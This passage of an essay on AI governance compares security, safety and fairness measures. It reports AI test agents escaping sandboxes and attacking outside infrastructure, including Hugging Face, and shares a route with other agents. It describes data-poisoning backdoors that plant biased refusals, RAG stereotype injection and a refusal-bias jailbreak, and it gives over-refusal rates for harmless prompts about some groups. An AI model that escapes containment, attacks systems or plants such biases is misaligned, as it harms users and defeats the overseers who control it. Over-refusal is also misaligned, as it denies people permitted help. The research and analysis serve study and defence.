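OpenAI also tested an easier remedy, which was to run the models with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products. This could reduce their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result qualifies the TechRadar article's claim that instructions and safety guardrails cannot compensate for weak infrastructure, since here they compensated for much of it. But if the same reduction applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still attack, and one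 of them could find a way out and tell the rest.

### Which should developers fix first?

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on how far a developer can trust the model. Suppose a developer runs N agents. Let a be the chance that an agent tries to get out, and c the chance that an agent which tries succeeds. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

P = 1 − (1 − a·c)^N

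With made-up values of N = 20,000, a = 1% and c = 0.1%, P is about 18%. Halving either a or c lowers P to just under 10%, so work on the model and work on the sandbox are equally useful if they cost the same. Reducing a by a factor of 100 lowers P to 0.2%.

Suppose the developer follows Rescorla's advice to designers and assumes the worst about the model, so that every agent tries to escape. With the same sandbox, an escape is practically certain. The sandbox would have to be a hundred times harder to break to bring the chance of an escape back to 18%. The July agents were also not independent, because one that found a route could tell the others, so c rose during the attack.

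On the security reading, developers should strengthen containment before they test another powerful model, and they can start now with known methods. On the alignment reading, they should also change the training before making models more capable, which raises c, and more persistent, which raises a.

OpenAI's later policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), emphasises different safeguards at each stage. During research, the first measure is to contain models in sandboxes. For internal use, OpenAI tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for customer release it adds protection against misuse at scale. Starting with containment makes sense because a developer can't rely on a model's good behaviour while training is still shaping it, but the July incident shows the risk of relying on containment alone.

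In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint addressed to governments in October 2026, OpenAI asks them to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks for help modernising cyber defences and for advanced AI to reach defenders before attackers have similar tools. It calls for safety requirements alongside the security ones, and wants the lessons of the agent incidents applied to alignment, monitoring and incident response.

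Companies know how to start meeting the security requests, but alignment is much less settled. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that nobody has yet mastered systems that can deceive, collude and hack their way out when blocked. He wants enforceable standards and independent oversight for both security and safety.

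## Does securing a model make it fairer?

OpenAI has been working on stronger sandboxes and better-behaved agents since July 2026, but these would not change how a model scores job applicants. Security can stop an attacker from making a model less fair, but some security measures also create unfairness. How much each effect matters depends on the definition of fairness, and the usual definitions conflict.

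### Three metrics and why they conflict

Suppose the screening company's model passes or rejects each applicant, and the company later learns which applicants could do the job. It could then check the model against three common metrics.

Demographic parity means that the model passes the same share of each group. The American "80% rule" is looser and requires only that one group's pass rate be at least four-fifths of the other's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restates this rule in terms of error rates. Equal true-positive rates mean that the model passes the same share of the qualified people in each group. Equal predictive value means that the people who pass are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

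A qualified applicant cares most about the true-positive rate, because it is her chance of an interview. A recruiter who sees only the applicants who passed can check only the predictive value.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these quantities constrain one another. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. TPR is the true-positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants who pass. Of all the group's applicants, a share p × TPR are qualified and pass, and a share (1 − p) × FPR are unqualified and pass. PPV is the qualified share of everyone who passes:

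PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true-positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and PPV and TPR are both 0.8 for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
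| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of group B. The model also falls far short of demographic parity. The company could reach parity by interviewing 50 people from group B, but at least 30 of them would be unqualified, so the predictive value for that group could not exceed 40%.

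The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, which predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and true-positive rate were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

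Setting a different threshold for each group can bring their error rates closer together, but people who pass are then more likely to be qualified in one group than in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a score that means the same probability in both groups, where 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are qualified. With a single threshold of 0.50, the false-positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and the model misses 28.2% of qualified people in the first and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to the first group's. But by Chouldechova's identity, only about 54% of the people who then pass from the second group are qualified, compared with 73% from the first.

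Some metrics can also improve without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false-positive rate falls if more people who will not reoffend become defendants and go free, even though the court wrongly detains the same number of people as before.

Security is no help in choosing among these metrics. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most and who should bear them.

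### Attacks that make a model less fair

Researchers have been developing attacks on the fairness of simple classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. In *Adversarial Bias* (2025), the attacker trains a stand-in for the target model and uses it to find the data points that most affect decisions about a chosen group. Poisoning those points makes the target model less fair to that group, but its overall accuracy stays about the same, so a developer who checks only accuracy may never notice the attack.

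Attackers can also misuse refusal training, which is meant to stop language models from answering harmful requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests about one group while answering the same requests about other groups. The attacker trains these refusals into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a model, and publishes the adapter for others to download.

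Researchers tested data poisoning on a medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and very few from anyone else. The researchers also built a hiring system in which a model summarises each CV and then judges the summary. After 1% poisoning aimed at Stanford graduates, the system rejected 27% of their suitable CVs, but only 2% of the same CVs when the researchers changed the name of the university. Stanford graduates aren't a protected group, but a university can be a proxy for one, as a women's college is for sex.

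The tested defences mostly failed. A detector built to spot poisoned adapters classified all ten in the study as harmless, though it caught other kinds of poisoning. Discarding the half of the training data that was hardest for the model to learn removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would remove. Further training on clean data weakened the attack, but one model still refused about a quarter of requests about men. Output filters don't help, because a refusal contains nothing harmful to detect. The attack did show up when the researchers submitted the same CVs with one detail changed, so in this case a simple fairness test would have exposed a security breach that the security tools missed.

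Attackers can also tamper with what a model reads instead of the model itself. Many systems search a collection of documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added documents that looked credible but supported a stereotype. The share of stereotyped answers about age rose from 20% to 90% for Llama-3-8B and from 20% to 70% for GPT-4o-mini. Every rate in that test is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests a sample of only about 20 questions, so the exact increases are unreliable. Wang and colleagues report good results from a defence that varies the search query and adds fairness instructions when the retrieved documents are one-sided. If the collection is private, ordinary access control would also help by making it harder for attackers to add documents.

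Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They trained small models on clean examples mixed with poisoned ones, which paired prompts in African American English with toxic replies. With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, a 3-billion-parameter model's toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 for prompts in that dialect, and from 0.8 to 4.5 for the same prompts in standard English.

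Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but their results are too erratic to show this. When they mixed 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples into 15,000 clean ones, one model's toxicity scores were 16.6, 1.5 and 2.4. With 200 poisoned examples, a model a third of its size scored 66.1. Their more useful finding is that GPT-4o, used as a second check, found stereotypes even in conditions where the toxicity score had barely moved. A filter for offensive words would miss this kind of bias.

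An attacker may be able to exploit bias already present in a model's guardrails, without planting any. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse hateful requests about some groups more readily than about others. It also demonstrated an attack that used this difference to get models to comply with requests they had refused. Here, making the refusals fairer would also make the model more secure.

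These experiments show that fairness depends partly on security. But they are laboratory demonstrations, mostly on small models, and none tested a current frontier model.

### Hiring audits with no attacker

The standard way to test for hiring bias is to send pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. American economists first did this with human employers. A study of 108 companies found that the companies called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

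Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings, invented four pairs of candidates for each, and asked each model whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, a larger gap than the human one. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the smallest gaps could be due to chance, given how many models were tested.

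The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, most strongly Claude 3 Haiku, by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave well, first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison includes only one earlier model. The closed models in the study were small or fast versions, not the developers' flagships.

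Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Being listed first among four candidates helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, although the estimates were too imprecise to show with confidence which effect was larger.

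Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with simpler audits. When they showed a model four copies of one application under different names, it ranked them equal every time. In a separate session, they asked models what the request had been for, and 89% of the time the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. They therefore relied on disguised comparisons, in which the applications also differed in quality. Models identified these as bias tests in only about 2% of their unprompted answers.

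The two audits conflict less than they appear to. Both include Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black names by about one point. Vohra and Ravikiran's main figures pool five models, which can hide a gap of that size in one of them. Both audits also rely on names, a weak signal of race that may work differently from a photograph, a dialect or a direct statement of race.

Stronger signals can produce larger effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements for six open-weight models acting as recruiters. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). Wording that hinted some people would not fit in lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. Rewriting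 the advertisements in more cooperative language reversed part of the penalty for women. But the main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which most real CVs don't contain, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

The direction of bias also varies between models, so an employer that switches models may replace one bias with its opposite. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names against the same CVs without names. Some models rated the named versions lower and others rated them higher. One model raised its rating of an underqualified candidate only when the name suggested the person was Black.

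All of this occurred without an attacker, but the audits support the separate-requirements view less than one might expect. The measured gaps in callbacks are mostly below 3 points, and the models closest to the frontier show no statistically clear gap, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoning attack opened a gap of 25 points between otherwise identical CVs. For a model with a one-point gap, halving the chance of a successful attack like this would improve fairness more than halving the existing bias only if that chance were above about 4%. Nobody knows the real figure, but an employer that downloads adapters from strangers has more reason to worry than one that uses a hosted model.

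### Guardrails that refuse some people more often

Developers often respond to jailbreaks by tightening filters and refusals. The mistakes these guardrails make are not spread evenly.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces the problem back before chatbots, to the programs that social media companies and researchers used to detect hate speech. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by models trained on widely used datasets. The people who labelled the data were part of the cause, since those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Other researchers had shown in 2018 that models can wrongly treat words that name a group as signs of abuse, because those words appear so often in abusive examples. These researchers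 proposed testing for this with artificial sentences.

Newer filters have similar faults. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects of English, including Indian and Jamaican English. One filter flagged harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones. The image generator treated the dialects similarly. The unfairness therefore came mainly from the guardrails, and a developer testing only the generator would not have found it.

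*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured trained refusals in 21 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% about Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. In one example, a related Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The same guardrails can protect some groups less than others. The model Airavata produced harmful text in response to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group.

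Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. Fewer unfair refusals therefore need not mean weaker protection, at least against the prompts in these tests. Newer versions do not always improve, as refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B.

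Models that interpret photographs show the same spread. *VISTA* (2026) found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of questions about pictures of Black people. Four of the six models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of questions for any group.

What users say about themselves can also affect whether a model answers them. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open-weight models more than 2,000 sentences to complete, with a line in which the user introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean sales executive. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to give no usable answer when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

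Haq and Saldías also replaced the introduction with a request written in African American or Singaporean English, which nearly eliminated the non-answers. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", which overstates the result, because only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 non-answers were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and may have little to do with safety training. The requests also dropped the introduction as well as changing the dialect, so the effect may not be due to dialect alone. The comparison between the Black and White introductions is cleaner because only one word differed.

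Switching to dialect would not be a satisfactory fix for the user, because the answers were somewhat more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías want guardrails that respond to more than explicit keywords.

Removing the guardrails does not reliably make a model fairer either. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards. Models tend to give simpler answers to questions in African American English, and this tendency was stronger without the safeguards, while accuracy fell by only 1%. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that safety training can reduce some differences between groups while creating others.

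There is also little evidence on this question for frontier models. Most of these studies use open-weight models with well under 100 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply and know exactly which version they have. Hosted frontier models also have filters around them, so outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

### What robustness and privacy can cost

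Two methods for protecting a model during training can reduce its accuracy more for some groups than for others. One is adversarial training. Lin and colleagues warn that it might make a model less fair, but they give no data to support this.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a model about any individual in its training data. The developer caps the influence of each person's record and adds random noise, which distorts results more for small groups. Suppose a company publishes the number of applicants who passed in each group, after adding a random error of about five people. The error changes the apparent pass rate by half a percentage point for a group of 1,000, but by ten points for a group of 50. Training a model is more complicated, but a small group still has fewer records over which the noise can average out. The cap can also limit what the model learns from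 unusual records, which may be the most informative ones about a minority.

Researchers first studied these losses in small classifiers, particularly image classifiers. The usual remedy is to give more weight in training to the groups that lose the most accuracy. This can narrow the gap between groups, though it often reduces overall accuracy or protection somewhat. It also requires the developer to know which records belong to which group, and privacy rules may discourage keeping that information.

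Those results do not transfer directly to frontier models, which train on far more data and do many different tasks, so the size of the effect in these models is an open question. A developer could measure it in its own model by comparing how well versions with and without the protection perform for each group.

### Who passes the identity check?

Developers increasingly restrict their models' most dangerous cyber and biology capabilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. This clearly improves security, but it tends to favour established institutions. A bank or a university laboratory can easily supply a company registration, a work email address and a referee. A freelance researcher, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a small firm in a country whose documents the developer cannot verify may be just as honest and still fail the check.

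Vetting also decides who passes, so the same metrics apply to it. In a made-up example, 99.9% of applicants from large institutions are honest, compared with 99% of independent applicants. If the developer approves 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the dishonest ones in each group, about 11 in every 100,000 approved institutional users will be dishonest, compared with about 112 in every 100,000 approved independents. The developer can treat honest applicants equally and accept about ten times the risk per approved independent, or equalise the risk by vetting independents more strictly, which would turn away more honest people.

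The fairness of the stricter policy depends on whether the difference in risk is real. A large employer's name is weak evidence of good intent, since spies and disgruntled staff work for large employers too. But an institution can supervise its staff and answer for what they do, which gives a developer some reason to trust it more.

A developer could reduce the unfairness by letting recognised researchers vouch for independent ones, offering supervised access on its own machines, or starting new users with small quotas and close logging. Each would take staff time and leave some risk. There is little evidence on how well such measures work. There is also little evidence of the unfairness, and the case for it rests mostly on how vetting works in principle. Measuring the unfairness would require approval rates for honest applicants, broken down by country and type of employer.

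A wrongful refusal can seriously harm small organisations, because they face many of the same attackers as large ones and have fewer people to defend them. They can fall back on an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, if they have the computers and expertise to run one.

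## How do laws and public bodies divide the three?

The British and American governments have given security and the gravest safety risks to one set of institutions and fairness to another. Technical institutes and national security agencies work with developers to examine whether frontier models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether humans could lose control of them. Equality bodies, employment regulators and courts deal with employers and banks that use models to make decisions about people, usually after somebody complains. The European Union has put both sets of duties into one law, but it will enforce the main fairness duties later.

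### Britain's AI Security Institute

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported.

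Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the institute's new name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched public expectations of such an organisation, and that over the previous 18 months AI systems had become clearly better at the tasks most relevant to national security. He added that the name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance (ways of checking AI systems).

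Kyle's written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), described the institute's subjects as "the priorities they have always focussed on". That doesn't match the remit Sunak announced, though it may be true of how the staff spent their time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute and now had no clear plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

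The new name is misleading in one respect, because the institute still does safety research in the sense used here, such as its count of unsanctioned actions by agents, described earlier. Kyle warned in both documents that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The government combined safety and security under the name of security and moved only fairness out.

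One argument for this division is that the fairness of a hiring score depends on the job, the applicants and the chosen metric, and people who test general-purpose models see none of these. But some unfairness arises in the guardrails, for example when a filter flags harmless prompts in a dialect. The institute's experts already attack those guardrails, often before release, and could check them for uneven refusals with little extra work. An employer using the model would find this much harder. Kyle's alternatives, at least as he described them, don't include such checks. One supports people who develop remedies for bias, and the other helps organisations adopt AI responsibly.

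### Who answers for a biased score in Britain?

Britain's laws against discrimination and the misuse of personal data already apply to AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased model can bring a claim against the employer under the Equality Act 2010. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that these laws take effect mainly once a system is in use. Regulators can't test a system before its release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

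This leaves the employer responsible for a model that it didn't train and may not understand. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It also found that people often don't know AI has affected a decision about them, in which case they wouldn't know to complain.

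Some officials have defended the current law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, similarly pointed to obligations Britain already meets, including through the Human Rights Act. Expert witnesses disagreed, telling the committee that a "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that can spread so widely, as Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports.

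The committee called for an AI Bill that places heavier duties on riskier systems, and for a single AI regulator. It suggested prohibitions ranging from subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling to the development of very powerful AI systems, with the details to be decided after a public consultation. An inquiry into discrimination, privacy and remedies therefore also proposed safety rules. The campaign group Privacy International, which gave evidence, says the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond (Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*).

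### Ten gaps in British law

A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, approached the subject from the angle of safety and security. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), it identified ten gaps in British protection, partly in response to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

Ministers have not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable. No law guarantees officials access to models, requires developers to produce safety evidence before release, provides for independent checks of that evidence, or makes developers report incidents. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee found weak controls on training, internal use and containment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Arrangements for liability and redress are also poor, and whistleblowers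 have too little protection.

The gap in controls on internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied.

Bias is not listed among the ten gaps, although missing definitions of harm and poor redress could both affect people whom a model treats unfairly. The committee addresses individual rights more directly in its list of five "distinct but interlocking" approaches to regulation. These are a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework that would provide protections and remedies, targeted rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation with a convention on AI safety. The committee warns that each approach has limitations when governments pursue it on its own.

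The hiring case shows why a duty to prevent harm and a right to a remedy cannot replace each other. The duty would make a developer act before anyone applies for a job, but it would cover bias only if ministers counted bias among the harms. A rejected applicant could enforce the right only after she had lost the job and found out why, though it would protect her even if the employer, rather than the developer, had introduced the bias.

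Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could pause high-risk training and suspend services. Both committees want a regulator, but neither proposal has become law so far.

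The government has concentrated on international rules. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for agreement on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people should be able to control AI and tell when it is going wrong; developers should be open about risks; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The guardrails do not mention discrimination, though the promise that AI will be "a force for good, not harm" could be read to cover it.

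### Voluntary testing in the United States

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The center would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would arrange voluntary tests with companies. Lutnick presented the change mainly as relief from regulation, whereas Kyle had presented the British one as a way to focus on graver risks.

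A year later, the administration asked companies for more through President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which asks them to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which standards officials apply, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

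In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, as governments have long done with technologies with both civilian and military uses. She objects to the secrecy. The US government has published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption products, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy thinks officials could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the tests secret.

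Her compromise suits reviews for cyberattacks, because a published test could help an attacker. It would suit fairness reviews less well, because a model can pass on one metric and fail on another, so an applicant who wants to challenge a score needs to know which metric the testers used.

A second voluntary measure followed in September 2026, when Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam's legal overview of frontier AI rules, *United States*, lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

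### Two disputes over national security

In two disputes with Anthropic in 2026, the American government first wanted fewer limits on the company's models and then wanted more. The first began when the defence department asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement that February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

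Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. That label normally applies to suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

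The department had a reasonable argument. Elected governments answer for what their armed forces do, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's veto. But a customer worried about this can buy from another company. By calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department treated a developer's safety limit as a threat to security. "Security first", in the sense of national security, would then mean removing a guardrail rather than protecting one against attackers.

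In the summer the government restricted access to Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days. In the same period OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy criticises the whole process for its lack of published criteria and fixed timelines, and sees little legal basis for it beyond government pressure. The criteria for choosing which organisations received approved access are also unpublished, so an organisation that failed to get access could not tell whether the reason was a real risk or a lack of connections.

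A developer therefore can't tell from a stated national security interest whether to tighten or loosen its guardrails. Protecting Claude's weights from theft, the kind of security Brundage mostly means, would not have settled either dispute.

### What would binding American rules cover?

So far, the binding American rules written for frontier developers come from the states. Tam explains that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

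Several proposals for national rules focus on severe harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 American proposal, would have government agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. This system would be based on the existing one for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that a model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

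The framework puts severe safety risks and security on the same scale because loss of control can happen without an attacker. The examiners' oversight would be "strictly focused on national security, not content moderation or business decisions", so they would probably have no authority to ask how a model scores job applicants, even though they would have full access to the model.

The framework is also relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department. It would require independent tests of military AI before use and make contractors disclose known risks and the limits of their testing. A developer that thought its model too unreliable for autonomous weapons would have to tell the government. The framework doesn't settle whether the developer could then refuse to supply the model.

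Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it could foreseeably cause great harm soon, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The draft defines great harm as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would still have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

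The condition about the source of the risk excludes fairness harms of any size. If a biased hiring model cost a million applicants $1,100 each, their combined loss of $1.1 billion would exceed the bill's threshold, but the government could not use this emergency power to stop the model. Lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the power to emergencies, but applicants would then need another remedy.

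The proposed FRONTIER Act also focuses on catastrophic risk. It would require very large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In September 2026, senators were discussing a broader "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, which would determine whether the duty extended beyond catastrophes.

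In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation defends a limited federal role. It wants states to stay free to legislate outside the areas with a clear link to national security, which are cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. A federal law this narrow would not override a state's rules on discrimination, but applicants' protection would depend on where they live.

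An October 2026 plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would do more at the federal level. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that it includes human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions AI has influenced. The technical standards she wants from NIST would address catastrophic harm. For fairness, the plan provides for review of individual decisions but no equivalent standard for the model.

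Because of this narrow focus, legislators' plans for frontier AI leave out a fairness requirement that would be easier to test than some of those they include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, objects that the plan's most important requirements rest on methods that don't yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that many building blocks do exist, such as voluntary government testing and state laws. For fairness, testers can already compare how a hiring model treats matched applications, though these comparisons are imperfect.

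The president, who said in September 2026 that existing powers were adequate, could also veto any binding federal law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs after that November's elections. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin sees more hope for narrower measures. One would write the security-first view into law almost literally, by barring companies from training more powerful models until they secure their model weights against theft.

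### How can Americans challenge a biased model?

American civil rights law applies to an employer's decisions regardless of the tools used to make them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without sufficient business justification. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they have to find a lawyer and gather the evidence themselves.

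Job applicants may be able to sue a software supplier as well as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs sued Workday for discrimination because employers had used its software to screen applicants. In 2024 a federal judge let him pursue claims that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminated. If other courts extended the ruling from hiring software to the underlying models, it would partly answer the complaint that developers pass all liability to their customers.

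Some states and cities have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in employment. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

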